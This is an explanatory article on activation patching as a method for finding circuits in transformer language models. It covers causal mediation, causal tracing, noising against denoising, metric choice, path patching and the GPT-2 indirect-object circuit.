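# Activation Patching as the Ground Truth for Circuits in Neural Networks

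## Components, circuits and why interventions are needed

Activation patching is an experimental method for studying how a trained neural network produces its output. The experimenter replaces one of the network's internal values with the value it takes on another input, and measures how the output changes. The method belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that explains a network's behaviour by its internal computations. Since about 2020, researchers have used patching, mostly on language models, to find which parts of a network carry out a given task. They call such a set of parts a circuit, and now judge faster ways of finding circuits by how well the results agree with patching.

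### The transformer as a graph

Nearly all of this work concerns the transformer, the architecture behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) says the transformer suits this kind of study because it is modular and its modules combine by addition.

A transformer language model processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. To predict the next token, it computes a score called a logit for each token in its vocabulary. A higher logit makes a token more probable. Given the prompt "The Eiffel Tower is in", a good model gives " Paris" a high logit.

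As the model turns tokens into logits, it keeps one vector, a list of numbers, for each position in the text. The vector starts as the token's embedding, which is learned for that token during training, and each layer adds to it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda et al., 2021) calls this vector the residual stream and treats it as a communication channel, because it does no processing of its own and the layers affect one another only through it. The vector has hundreds of entries in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones.

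Two kinds of component, attention heads and MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers, add to the stream. An attention head moves information between positions. At each position, it assigns weights to that position and the earlier ones, takes a weighted average of vectors derived from their residual streams, and adds a transformed version of the average to the stream at the current position. The heads in a layer run in parallel. Standard code joins their results before a final matrix multiplication, but Elhage and colleagues show that this is equivalent to running each head separately and summing the outputs, so it is sensible to study a single head. An MLP layer works on one position at a time. It multiplies the stream by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function to each resulting number, and multiplies by a second matrix. The numbers between the two multiplications are the layer's neurons.

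Write $x_0$ for the embedding at some position, $a_{\ell,h}$ for the output of head $h$ in layer $\ell$, and $m_\ell$ for the output of that layer's MLP. After $L$ layers the residual stream is

$$x_L = x_0 + \sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\Big(\sum_h a_{\ell,h} + m_\ell\Big).$$

The stream is a running sum in which every contribution remains a separate term. A final matrix, the unembedding, turns $x_L$ into logits. The formula leaves out normalisation, which rescales the stream before each component receives it and again before the unembedding. Barez and colleagues justify the omission by arguing that, for a fixed input, normalisation does little more than multiply all the terms by a common factor. Although the terms add up in the stream, the effects of changing them may not, because each later component applies a nonlinear function to the sum of everything before it.

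The sum also determines the graph's connections. A component's output stays in the stream unless a later component cancels it, so a component in layer 1 can feed one in layer 30 directly. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) counts the connections in a two-layer model, treating each attention layer as one node. The first attention layer receives only the embedding, which makes one connection. The first MLP receives the embedding and the first attention layer's output, which makes two. The second attention layer receives three terms, the second MLP four, and the final output five, for a total of 15. When the paper treats the attention layers' inner operations as separate nodes, the total rises to 23, so the size of the graph depends on how finely one divides the model.

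An *activation* is the value that a part of the network computes on a given input. A *component* is a part whose activation an experimenter can replace, such as an attention head, an MLP layer or a neuron. An *edge* is a connection that carries one component's output to a later component. A *circuit* is the subgraph of components and edges said to perform a given task. *Seeing Through Circuits* (2026), a study of image models, formally defines a circuit as a choice of 1 (included) or 0 (excluded) for every edge. The small model has 15 edges, so it has $2^{15} = 32{,}768$ possible circuits.

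Most of those choices are of no interest, and definitions differ on how to identify the good ones. In one family of methods, as Barez and colleagues describe it, the researcher writes a dataset of prompts that exercise some capability and looks for a minimal set of components that reproduces the model's performance on them. A circuit in this sense is always specific to a task and a set of prompts. When an edge is left out, the later component still requires an input value in its place, and the researcher has to choose that value. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, a monograph on deep learning theory, includes this choice in the definition of a circuit as a small subgraph sufficient to reproduce the behaviour "under specified interventions".

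### Why reading activations is not enough

A less intrusive approach would be to record activations as the model runs on many inputs, then look for activations that carry the relevant information. The usual tool is the probe, a small classifier trained to predict some property of the input from an activation alone. If a probe can predict from the output of layer 6 whether the subject of a sentence is singular or plural, then that output contains the information, but the model may not use it. Belinkov (2021), in the review *Probing Classifiers*, observes that early work largely assumed that models use the information probes find. He also reports later experiments in which some probes had found features the model used and others had not.

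Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, prove that a probe can recover information from a unit that has no influence on the output. Their example is a network small enough to check by hand, which takes three whole numbers $i$, $j$ and $k$ and returns their sum. Its three hidden units compute $i+j$, $i+j+k$ and $k$. The output weights are 0, 1 and 0, so the output is a copy of the second unit. Probes recover $i+j$ from the first unit and $k$ from the third without error, yet neither unit affects the result.

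Changing one weight makes the example harsher. Let the first unit add $k$ as well. Units 1 and 2 now hold the same number on every input, and that number is the right answer. Each correlates perfectly with the output, so no amount of recording from normal runs can tell them apart. Setting them by hand can. On the input (1, 2, 3) both units hold 6. On (4, 5, 6) they would hold 15, so take 15 as the value to insert:

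| Run on the input (1, 2, 3) | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing changed | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Unit 1 set to 15 | 15 | 6 | 6 |
| Unit 2 set to 15 | 6 | 15 | 15 |

The mistake is easy to catch here because the output weights can be inspected directly. But in a trained transformer, the path from an activation to a logit runs through many nonlinear components, so tracing it from the weights is rarely practical.

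This matters somewhat less in real models than the toy network might suggest, but it still matters. Geiger and colleagues also trained a version of BERT, an early transformer, to judge how the meanings of two sentences relate. Probes for the relation between a matched pair of words, such as the two subject nouns, reached nearly 100% accuracy at every location tested except above two special marker tokens. Scores that are high almost everywhere give little help in finding where the model uses the information. When they compared these probes with control probes trained on arbitrary labels, only the last few layers stood out, and for these word pairs the probes and the interventions showed similar trends. The comparison was useless for quantifiers and negation, because a probe can memorise such a small set of words.

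*Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) split a language model's activations into features with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites each activation as a combination of a few recurring patterns. It ranked the features both by how heavily a probe relied on them and by how strongly small changes to them moved the model's preference between "True" and "False". The two rankings partly overlapped. Removing the shared features flipped the model's answer substantially more often than removing the same number of features that only the probe relied on. So a probe may pick up both information the model uses and information it doesn't, and the probe's accuracy doesn't show which is which.

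### Interventions

In the standard form of this distinction, given by the computer scientist Judea Pearl, a relationship is associational if the joint distribution of the observed variables is enough to define it, and causal if it is not (Pearl, 2009, *Causal inference in statistics*). In Pearl's example, a doctor can't work out from the joint distribution of symptoms and diseases whether curing the symptom would cure the disease. Causal questions therefore need their own notation. $P(Y=y \mid X=x)$ is the probability of $y$ among the cases where $X$ happens to equal $x$, whereas $P(Y=y \mid do(X=x))$ is its probability when someone forces $X$ to equal $x$ in every case.

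In the modified adding network, unit 1 correlates with the output but does not affect it. In normal runs, whenever unit 1 holds 15, the output is also 15. If the experimenter forces unit 1 to 15, the output is still the sum of the three input numbers. The correlation arises because the input determines both the unit's value and the output. Forcing the unit to a value removes the input's influence on it.

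*The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) describes interventions using structural causal models, in which each variable has a function that computes it from its direct causes. An intervention $do(Z=z')$ replaces the function for $Z$ with a constant function that returns $z'$. This removes the arrows into $Z$ from the graph but leaves every other function unchanged, so the effects propagate forward from $Z$. A neural network already has this form, with the input set from outside and the activations and logits computed from it. Its computational graph is the causal graph, so nobody has to infer the causal graph from data.

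Experimenters have unusual control over neural networks, which Geiger and colleagues call "completely closed and controlled systems". In medicine or economics, causal inference is difficult largely because some variables go unmeasured and because nobody can observe the same patient both with and without the drug. *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (2021), an essay by a researcher who studies artificial networks, lists as their first advantage over brains that researchers can record every neuron's response to as many stimuli as they like. Researchers can also overwrite any of those values and run the same input again with nothing else disturbed. The network has no internal randomness, as *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) points out, so a fixed input and a fixed intervention determine every activation and the output. Randomness enters a language model's text only afterwards, when software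 samples a token from the output probabilities. The experimenter can therefore run an input with and without the intervention and measure the difference with no sampling error, although averages over prompts still depend on which prompts were used.

### Forward passes, backward passes and gradients

A forward pass is a single run of the network from input to output. It computes each activation from earlier ones. Every intervention of the kind in the table needs its own forward pass, or at least the part after the changed value.

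A backward pass starts from one number at the output, such as a logit, and applies the chain rule back through the graph. A single pass gives the derivative of that number with respect to every activation. Developers also use backward passes to train networks, using the derivatives with respect to the weights.

The gradient is the collection of these derivatives. For each activation, it gives the rate at which the output changes when that activation changes very slightly and the rest of the network responds. It is therefore a causal quantity, unlike the accuracy of a probe. Geiger and colleagues describe a derivative as the limit of the effect of increasing a neuron by a small amount, as the amount shrinks to zero. In the adding network, the derivative of the output is 0 for unit 1 and 1 for unit 2, which is correct for both. Multiplying the derivative for unit 2 by the size of the change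 gives the exact effect of setting that unit to 15, $1 \times (15-6) = 9$. This works because the output is a linear function of the units. A transformer's output is not a linear function of its activations, so a derivative taken at 6 may not predict what happens at 15.

### What would make a circuit the true one

An intervention directly measures what happens to the output when a given activation is set to a given value on a given input. Researchers want to conclude from such measurements that a particular set of components and edges is the circuit for the task, which is a broader claim. Nobody has an independent list of the right components in a trained language model, so researchers use the interventions themselves as the ground truth. This leaves open in what sense interventions can identify the true circuit.

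Different interventions can support different conclusions about whether a unit matters, even when every result is exact. Suppose the adding network's output is the larger of units 1 and 2 instead of a copy of unit 2. On the input (1, 2, 3), both units hold 6 and the output is 6. Setting either unit alone to 0 leaves the output at 6, so a researcher who tests one unit at a time with the value 0 will conclude that neither matters. But setting both to 0 lowers the output to 0, and setting unit 1 alone to 15 raises it to 15.

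The circuit is also hard to identify. If we keep unit 1 and hold unit 2 at 0, the network still adds correctly on every input, and the same is true if we keep unit 2 and hold unit 1 at 0. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) defines a circuit as a sparse subset of edges whose execution preserves the target behaviour. By that definition, the network has two circuits with no hidden unit in common. If a circuit must instead contain everything that contributes to the behaviour, the network has one circuit containing both units. Further experiments on the network cannot decide between these descriptions, because both imply the same behaviour on every run and differ only in how they define "circuit". Zhao likewise cautions that, in real models, a successful patch does not prove that the patched variable is the only cause of the behaviour, and a failed patch does not prove that the variable is irrelevant.

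## Swapping one activation and measuring the effect

In the adding network, the replacement value 15 came from a run on another input, while the 0 was arbitrary. Activation patching uses values from real runs, copying an activation from a run on one prompt into a run on another prompt that calls for a different answer. If the prompts differ in a single detail, the copied activation can change little else.

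### The procedure

Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, explain the method with a pair of landmarks. The clean prompt is "The Eiffel Tower is in", with the answer "Paris". The corrupted prompt is "The Colosseum is in", with the answer "Rome". The two should have the same number of tokens, so that each position in one matches a position in the other. The experiment takes three runs:

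1. Run the model on the clean prompt and store, or cache, its activations.
2. Run it on the corrupted prompt and record the output.
3. Run it on the corrupted prompt again, but overwrite one component's activation with the cached clean value. The later layers then compute as usual from the altered state.

If the model answers "Rome" in the second run and "Paris" in the third, the patched activation was enough to change the answer. Usually the change is smaller, so the experimenter needs a number. The common choice is the logit difference, here the logit for "Paris" minus the logit for "Rome". Writing $m$ for the logit difference in each run, the normalised effect of the patch is

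$$\text{effect} = \frac{m_{\text{patched}} - m_{\text{corrupted}}}{m_{\text{clean}} - m_{\text{corrupted}}}.$$

Suppose the logit difference is +3 in the clean run, −1 in the corrupted run and +1 in the patched run. The effect is $(1-(-1))/(3-(-1)) = 2/4 = 0.5$, so patching this one activation restores half of the logit difference lost to the corruption. A score of 0 means the patch made no difference, and 1 means it fully restored the clean score. Scores can also fall outside this range. For example, a negative score means the clean activation pushed the model further towards "Rome". The formula becomes unstable when the two prompts give nearly the same logit difference, because the denominator is close to zero.

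The experimenter repeats the third run for every component of interest and plots the scores. GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model common in this literature, has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each, so patching each head separately takes 144 runs for each pair of prompts.

The choice of prompts limits what the sweep can find. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) show this in *How to use and interpret activation patching* with the prompt "The Colosseum is in". Pairing it with "The Louvre is in" picks out the parts of the model that process the landmark. Pairing it with an Italian translation picks out the parts that register the language. A pair ending in "the city of" and "the country of" picks out the parts that select which fact about the landmark to give. A component with the same activation on both prompts always scores 0, however much the model depends on it, because the patch replaces a value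 with itself. For the landmark pair, that could include a component that makes the next word a place name.

### Gender bias and mediation effects

Three lines of work brought this procedure to language models between 2020 and 2022, each under its own name. Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, used mediation analysis, a method from statistics for measuring how much of a cause's effect passes through an intermediate variable. In Pearl's example, a drug acts on a disease directly, but it also gives some patients headaches, and the aspirin they take for them affects the disease too. Vig and colleagues treated the prompt as the cause, like the drug, and a neuron or attention head as the intermediate variable, like the aspirin.

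They measured gender bias in several sizes of GPT-2. After "The nurse said that", the model gave "he" a probability of about 3.1% and "she" about 22.4%, a ratio of 0.14. When they changed "nurse" to "man", the probabilities became 31.5% and 2.4%, a ratio of 13.1. The total effect is the proportional change in the ratio:

$$\text{total effect} = \frac{13.1}{0.14} - 1 \approx 92.6.$$

Two more runs split this effect into an indirect part, which passes through a given neuron, and a direct part, which does not. To measure the *indirect effect*, we keep "nurse" in the prompt but set the neuron to the value it takes when the prompt contains "man". This run is an activation patch. To measure the *direct effect*, we change "nurse" to "man" in the prompt but hold the neuron at its "nurse" value.

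To test attention heads, Vig and colleagues used sentences such as "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she". The continuation "was caring" implies that "she" is the nurse, and "was screaming" implies that "she" is the farmer. They replaced each head's attention weights with those from the same sentence ending in "he". In GPT-2 small, patching ten of the 144 heads together had as large an effect as patching all 144. The first six heads their search selected were in layers 4 and 5. The heads also acted largely independently, since across the GPT-2 models the sum of their separate effects came within about 11% of the effect of patching every head at once.

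The results for neurons were very different. On 2,873 prompts of the nurse type, patching all the neurons of GPT-2 small at the profession word gave an average effect of 112.3, but the effects of patching them one by one added up to only 4.0. Vig and colleagues concluded that neurons work in synergy, but some of the gap may come from the metric. The logarithm of the ratio is the logit difference between "he" and "she". An effect of 112.3 multiplies the ratio by 113.3, which raises the logit difference by $\ln 113.3 \approx 4.7$. If a thousand neurons each contributed an equal, independent share of that rise, each one alone would increase the ratio by about 0.47%, and their separate effects would add up to about 4.7, close to the measured 4.0. This check is rough because the published figures are averages over very uneven prompts, but it shows that a gap this large can arise without any interaction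 between neurons.

### Interchange interventions

The second line of work started from a hypothesis about the algorithm a network uses. Geiger, Richardson and Potts (2020), in *Neural Natural Language Inference Models Partially Embed Theories of Lexical Entailment*, studied a BERT model trained to judge whether one sentence entails another. The two sentences in each of their 2,678 pairs differ by one word. "The three children are not holding plants" entails "The three children are not holding flowers", but without the "not" the entailment runs the other way. A simple algorithm solves every pair. It works out which of the two words is more general, then reverses the result if the sentences contain "not".

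If BERT works like this, it should store the relation between the two words somewhere, and swapping the vector at that location should have a predictable effect. The experimenter takes the vector from one sentence pair and inserts it while the model processes another. The model's output should stay the same if the two word pairs stand in the same relation and flip if they stand in opposite relations. Geiger, Richardson and Potts called this swap an interchange intervention. They considered 36 candidate locations, 12 layers above each of three tokens, and chose the most promising one after random trials. They then ran every possible swap there, about 7 million in all.

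They then looked for groups of examples in which every swap gave the predicted verdict. The largest four contained 98, 63, 47 and 37 examples. If the swaps had affected the output at random, the expected number of such groups with more than 20 members would have been below $10^{-8}$, so the match is not an accident. But it is quite limited, since even the largest group is less than 4% of the dataset. The search was greedy and covered only one location thoroughly, so larger groups may exist.

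In their 2021 paper, Geiger and colleagues illustrate the general form of the test with a network that adds three numbers. They hypothesise that one location holds the sum of the first two numbers and another holds the third. If so, running the network on (1, 2, 3) with the first location's value taken from a run on (4, 5, 6) should give $4+5+3=12$ instead of 6. If the location held only the first number, the same swap would give $4+2+3=9$. Researchers can therefore use this kind of test to identify what a representation contains, whereas a normalised effect measures only how much the output changed.

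They applied the test to a BERT model and a harder set of inferences, using 1,000 examples and a million ordered pairs for each candidate location. For almost every intermediate step of the algorithm that had generated the dataset, they found a location where BERT matched the algorithm on a substantial group of examples. The groups were much smaller for an LSTM, an older type of network that was also far less accurate on the task itself (46% against BERT's 88%). The test is precise, but the researcher needs a candidate algorithm before starting. Most later work on circuits measures only the size of a swap's effect.

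### Causal tracing of facts

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, used patching to find where a model retrieves facts, and called the method causal tracing. They corrupted the original prompt instead of using a second one. In "The Space Needle is in downtown", they added random noise to the embeddings of "The Space Needle", with a standard deviation three times that of the embeddings themselves, so that the model could no longer reliably answer "Seattle". They then restored one clean vector at a time and measured how much of the probability of "Seattle" came back. Each vector was the whole residual stream at one position after one layer, so it included everything that earlier components had added there.

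The experiment covered 1,000 facts that GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion parameters, 48 layers) completes correctly. On average, the noise cut the probability of the right answer from 27.0% to about 8.5%, a total effect of 18.6 percentage points before rounding. Restoring a single vector at layer 15, at the last token of the subject, raised the probability by 8.7 points, or 47% of the total effect. Restoring vectors in the late layers at the last token of the prompt also had strong effects, as expected, because the model computes its prediction from the final vector there. The new finding was the strong effect in the middle layers, several words before the answer.

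To find the components responsible, they restored the outputs of MLP layers and attention layers separately. Restoring a single layer had almost no effect, so they restored ten neighbouring layers at once. At the last subject token, restoring MLP layers had an average effect of up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention layers. When they restored early vectors but kept the MLPs at that position fixed to their corrupted values, the effect of the lowest layers disappeared. This suggests that information about the subject has to pass through the middle MLPs before it can affect the answer. They therefore proposed that the middle MLPs recall facts about a subject as the model processes its last token.

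Some prompts don't fit the averages. In one about the headquarters of Mitsubishi Electric, the important token was "Mitsubishi", not "Electric". When Zhang and Nanda repeated the MLP experiment with windows of 3, 5 and 10 layers, the peak effect was 1.40, 1.75 and 1.59 times the sum of the effects of patching the same layers one at a time. A strong effect for a window is therefore evidence about its layers working together and can't be divided among them. Zhang and Nanda also prefer swapping in a similar name to adding noise, because noise can put the model in states unlike any it was trained on. A strong effect doesn't by itself show that a location is a good place to edit a fact.

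### Noising and denoising

In all the examples so far, the patch carried a clean value into a corrupted run, which Heimersheim and Nanda call denoising. In the opposite experiment, noising, the experimenter runs the clean prompt and patches in a corrupted value. Causal tracing is a form of denoising, even though it adds noise to the input, because it patches in clean values. Denoising tests whether an activation is sufficient to restore the clean behaviour, and noising tests whether it is necessary to maintain it, so the two can give opposite answers.

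Suppose two components, $a$ and $b$, both equal 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one. The output could be $\min(a,b)$, which behaves like a logical AND because it is 1 only if both components are 1, or $\max(a,b)$, which behaves like an OR.

| Output | Clean run | Corrupted run | Denoise $a$ | Noise $a$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\min(a,b)$ | 1 | 0 | $\min(1,0)=0$, no change from 0 | $\min(0,1)=0$, a fall from 1 |
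| $\max(a,b)$ | 1 | 0 | $\max(1,0)=1$, a rise from 0 | $\max(0,1)=1$, no change from 1 |

The results for $b$ are the same. Denoising alone therefore makes both components look irrelevant in the AND network, as does noising alone in the OR network. The earlier version of the adding network that output the larger of two units was an example of the OR case. If the output were the average $(a+b)/2$, each component would score 0.5 under both denoising and noising.

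With only two components, denoising $a$ and noising $b$ leave the network in the same state, $a=1$ and $b=0$. The experiments differ only in the starting point the experimenter compares that state with. In a real model with hundreds of components, the resulting states are also very different, because nearly all the other components are corrupted after denoising one and clean after noising one.

Vig and colleagues had effectively already compared noising and denoising. If "man" is the clean prompt and "nurse" the corrupted one, their indirect effect measures denoising, and the total effect minus the direct effect measures noising. For the attention heads with the largest effects in GPT-2 small, the direct and indirect effects added up to roughly the total, so noising and denoising had roughly the same effect. They found this additivity surprising in such a nonlinear model, and it may not hold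 for other tasks.

In *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues looked for all three arrangements in GPT-2 small. The model had to complete sentences such as "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a bottle of milk to" with "Mary". They built one circuit by noising and another by denoising, then sorted the edges by where they appeared. Edges found only by noising should belong to AND arrangements, edges found only by denoising to OR arrangements, and edges found by both to arrangements in which the inputs add up. To check this, they removed one or two edges leading into the same component. Removing one edge did about as much damage as removing two in the AND group, but little damage in the OR group. In the additive group, removing two did much more damage than removing one. The labels therefore correspond to real differences in behaviour, and using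 only noising or only denoising will miss some of the edges that matter.

### Why a sufficient component is not the whole circuit

Denoising has another limitation, even when the patch restores the output completely. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate it with an imaginary circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head in the first layer copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer responds to the two words together and raises the logit for "Prize". No other component affects the prediction. The corrupted prompt consists of random words.

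Denoising the neuron alone restores "Prize". Denoising the head alone does not, because the neuron also needs the embedding of "Peace", which is still corrupted. Denoising the neuron doesn't show that the head and embeddings matter, because the neuron's cached value comes from a run in which they were all clean and already includes their effects. Someone who used only denoising might therefore report a circuit of one neuron. Noising shows that the neuron, the head and both embeddings are necessary, because corrupting any one of them destroys the answer.

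Denoising found a cross-section of the circuit, a place through which all the relevant information passes on its way to the output. Patching any complete cross-section restores the behaviour, and a circuit usually has several. The most extreme is the residual stream at the last position after the last layer. Patching it always restores the clean output because the model computes its logits from nothing else, so the result is uninformative. Meng and colleagues' vector at layer 15 is a partial cross-section. Its effect of 8.7 points includes whatever earlier layers contributed at that position, so it doesn't imply that the computation takes place in layer 15.

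The same difference appears when an experimenter patches individual connections, a refinement known as path patching. In the Nobel circuit, restoring the connections from "Nobel" to the head and from "Peace" to the neuron is enough to bring back "Prize" in a corrupted run. To keep "Prize" in a clean run while corrupting everything else, the experimenter has to leave both of those connections clean, as well as the one from the head to the neuron.

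### Choosing the metric

A patch changes the logits of every token in the vocabulary, and the experimenter has to reduce that change to one number. One option is accuracy, the share of prompts that the model gets right, but it changes only when a patch makes a wrong answer right or a right answer wrong. In the worked example, the corrupted logit difference was −1. A patch that raises it to −0.2 leaves the answer wrong and accuracy unchanged, while one that raises it to +0.2 makes the answer right and counts as a full success. Since many components usually contribute a little each, accuracy can miss most of them and overstate the one that happens to change the answer.

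Probability is continuous, but equal changes in logit difference can change it by unequal amounts. If "Paris" and "Rome" are the only candidates, raising the logit difference from −1 to +1 increases the probability of "Paris" from 27% to 73%, while raising it from +3 to +5 increases the probability only from 95% to 99%. The same contribution from a component can therefore look large or negligible depending on the logit difference produced by the rest of the model.

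Probability also can't fall below zero, so measuring it can miss components that work against the right answer. In the "John and Mary" task, two attention heads in GPT-2 small lower the score for "Mary". When Zhang and Nanda changed the second "John" to "Mary", making "John" the right answer, the average probability of "Mary" was only 0.03, so no patch could reduce it by more than that. They counted a head as detected if its effect was more than two standard deviations from the mean, which for a negative effect meant below −0.027. One of the two heads scored −0.022 and was missed. Measuring the logit difference, which has no lower limit, detected both. When they replaced all the names with unrelated ones, the probability of the original answer fell to 0.0005, and measuring probability detected neither head.

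The logit difference also splits into contributions from the model's components. Let $u_c$ and $u_w$ be the unembedding vectors that produce the logits for the correct and wrong answers. Leaving out normalisation as before, the logit difference is $(u_c-u_w)\cdot x_L$. Because $x_L$ is a sum, the logit difference is too. A head's direct contribution is the term $(u_c-u_w)\cdot a_{\ell,h}$, which does not depend on the other terms, although its indirect contribution through later components can. The subtraction also removes anything that raises both logits equally. A head that adds the same amount to the logit of every name cancels out, which helps when a researcher wants to know how the model chooses between "John" and "Mary".

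A patch can improve the logit difference by lowering the wrong answer's logit without raising the right one's, and simply breaking the model can do this. In the worked example, a patch that wipes out all preference between "Paris" and "Rome" moves the logit difference from −1 to 0 and scores $(0+1)/4 = 0.25$, though it has restored nothing. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore recommend checking the two logits separately and computing several metrics, which takes little extra computation once the runs are done. One option is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which compares the probabilities of all tokens in two runs. It is sensitive to any departure from the clean output, including many unrelated to the task.

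The choice of metric can change a study's conclusion. Zhang and Nanda repeated the factual-recall experiment and compared the total effect of MLP patches at the last subject token with the total at the middle subject tokens. When they corrupted the input with noise, as in the original study, the last token's effect was 1.74 times that of the middle tokens measured by probability, but 0.77 times measured by logit difference. When they swapped in a similar name instead, the ratios were 4.33 and 1.22. So the special role of the last subject token, which is central to Meng and colleagues' account of factual recall, depends partly on their decision to measure probability.

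## From single effects to a whole circuit

Activation patching scores each component but doesn't show how the components connect. If patching an attention head lowers the logit difference, the head may affect the logits directly, or it may supply information to a later head that does. In the second case, both heads can score highly, and the scores don't show which head depends on the other. To find the connections, researchers have to patch them one at a time.

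### Path patching

A changed activation normally affects the output by every route available. Path patching confines the change to chosen routes. Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, explain the idea with a network of two layers and a residual stream. To put numbers to it, let the first layer compute $2x$ and let the second square whatever is in the stream. On the clean input 1, the first layer adds 2, which brings the stream to 3. The second adds 9, so the output is 12. On the corrupted input 2, the first layer's output is 4. There are three ways to insert that 4 into the clean run:

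| What receives the corrupted value | Second layer adds | Output | Change from 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second layer and final sum (an ordinary activation patch) | $(1+4)^2=25$ | $1+4+25=30$ | +18 |
| Final sum only | $(1+2)^2=9$ | $1+4+9=14$ | +2 |
| Second layer only | $(1+4)^2=25$ | $1+2+25=28$ | +16 |

The first layer therefore has a direct effect of 2 on the output and an effect of 16 through the second layer. These add up to the full effect only because this network's output is a plain sum. In a transformer, the final normalisation alone can make the sum of the two effects differ from the full effect.

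Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues generalise this by giving each path its own copy of the input. With $f_0$ and $f_1$ for the two layers, the network becomes

$$G(x_0,x_1,x_2,x_3)=f_1\big(f_0(x_3)+x_2\big)+f_0(x_1)+x_0.$$

Setting all four copies to 1 gives the clean output of 12, and changing only $x_3$ to 2 gives the 28 in the last row. An experimenter can now test a claim about any set of paths by feeding the clean input to the paths that supposedly matter and the corrupted input to the rest, then measuring how much the output changes.

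Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, had introduced path patching in a narrower form, for a connection from one attention head (the sender) to a later part of the model (the receiver). It takes four forward passes:

1. Run the clean prompt and cache every activation.
2. Run the corrupted prompt and cache every activation.
3. Run the clean prompt with the sender's output replaced by its corrupted value and every other head's output frozen at its clean value. The MLPs and normalisation recompute. Record the value that reaches the receiver.
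4. Run the clean prompt once more and overwrite only the receiver with the recorded value. Everything after the receiver recomputes as usual. Measure the logit difference.

Freezing the other heads in the third pass blocks every route from sender to receiver that goes through them. Routes through MLPs stay open, so "direct" here means "through no other attention head". When the receiver is the residual stream after the last layer, the fourth pass only converts it into logits, and the result is the sender's direct effect on the output. When the receiver is an earlier head, the result measures how much the connection between the two heads contributes to the answer. The procedure is a form of noising because it patches corrupted values into a clean run.

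### The indirect-object circuit

Wang and colleagues developed the method to explain how GPT-2 small picks "Mary" as the next word after "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". They call this task indirect object identification. A three-step rule solves it: list the names so far, discard any that occurs twice, and output the one that remains. They generated prompts from 15 sentence templates and 100 first names. The average logit difference between the two names was 3.56 over 100,000 prompts, and the model preferred the right name 99.3% of the time. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*, a 2026 paper, reports only 79.7% accuracy for the same model on this task, so the success rate depends heavily on the prompts or on how answers are scored. Wang and colleagues made the corrupted prompts by putting three unrelated names into the same template, which keeps the grammar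 intact but removes the repetition.

They searched backwards from the output. At the last token, path patching from each head to the logits picked out five heads. Corrupting three of them, 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0, sharply lowered the logit difference. (Head 9.6 is head 6 of layer 9, with both counts starting at zero.) These *name movers* attend from the last token to "Mary" and copy the name into the prediction. To check that they copy names in general, the researchers passed other names through the heads' weights. The input name was among the five highest logits more than 95% of the time, against less than 20% for an average head. Corrupting the other two heads, 10.7 and 11.10, raised the logit difference. These *negative name movers* attend to the same names but lower their logits, perhaps as a hedge against confident mistakes.

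The researchers next investigated why the name movers attend to "Mary" and not to "John". A head's attention depends on a query vector computed at the current position and a key vector at each position it can attend to. The head averages a third set of vectors, the values, giving more weight to positions whose keys better match the query. Queries, keys and values can each be the receiver in a path patch. Patching into the name movers' queries identified four heads in layers 7 and 8. When the researchers corrupted all four connections together, the name movers attended more to the first "John". The four heads normally direct attention away from the subject of the sentence, hence the name *S-inhibition heads*.

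The S-inhibition heads attend from the last token to the second "John", so the researchers path-patched into their values at that position. Two of the four heads they found attend from the second "John" back to the first. The other two attend to the token just after the first "John", here "went". This is the usual pattern of an *induction head*, which attends to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current one. It can do this because a *previous-token head* in an earlier layer has copied "John" to the position of "went". The circuit also includes three heads with less clear-cut attention, which act through the S-inhibition heads' keys.

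| Type of head | Number | Attends from | Attends to | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | 2 | "went" | first "John" | Records at "went" that "John" came before it |
| Duplicate-token | 3 | second "John" | first "John" | Signals that the name has occurred before, and where |
| Induction | 4 | second "John" | "went" | Gives the same signal by another route |
| S-inhibition | 4 | last token | second "John" | Turns the name movers away from "John" |
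| Name mover | 3 | last token | "Mary" | Raises the logit for "Mary" |
| Negative name mover | 2 | last token | "Mary" | Lowers the logit for "Mary" |
| Backup name mover | 8 | last token | varies | Copies the name if the name movers stop working |

The circuit contains 26 of the model's 144 attention heads. Each one matters only at certain token positions, so the circuit includes just 1.1% of all head-position pairs. These counts exclude the MLPs, which all stay in place when the circuit runs. Removing all the MLPs after the first layer lowers the logit difference to −1.1, so the model can't do without them. The 26 heads explain how the model moves information between words, but they leave much of the processing at each word unexplained.

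The search established who sends to whom. To learn what the S-inhibition heads send, Wang and colleagues turned to joint patching. They replaced the outputs of all four heads with values from altered sentences. With random names in the same positions, the logit difference fell only from 3.55 to 2.45. With the same names but the first "John" and "Mary" in swapped positions, it fell to −0.99, so the model now preferred "John". Over six such combinations, the results roughly fit

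$$\text{logit difference}\approx 2.31\,p+0.99\,t,$$

where $p$ is 1 if the position information is correct and −1 if it is reversed, and $t$ is 1, 0 or −1 if the information about the name is correct, random or reversed. The heads therefore pass on mostly a pointer to where the repeated name first occurred, and only secondarily the name itself.

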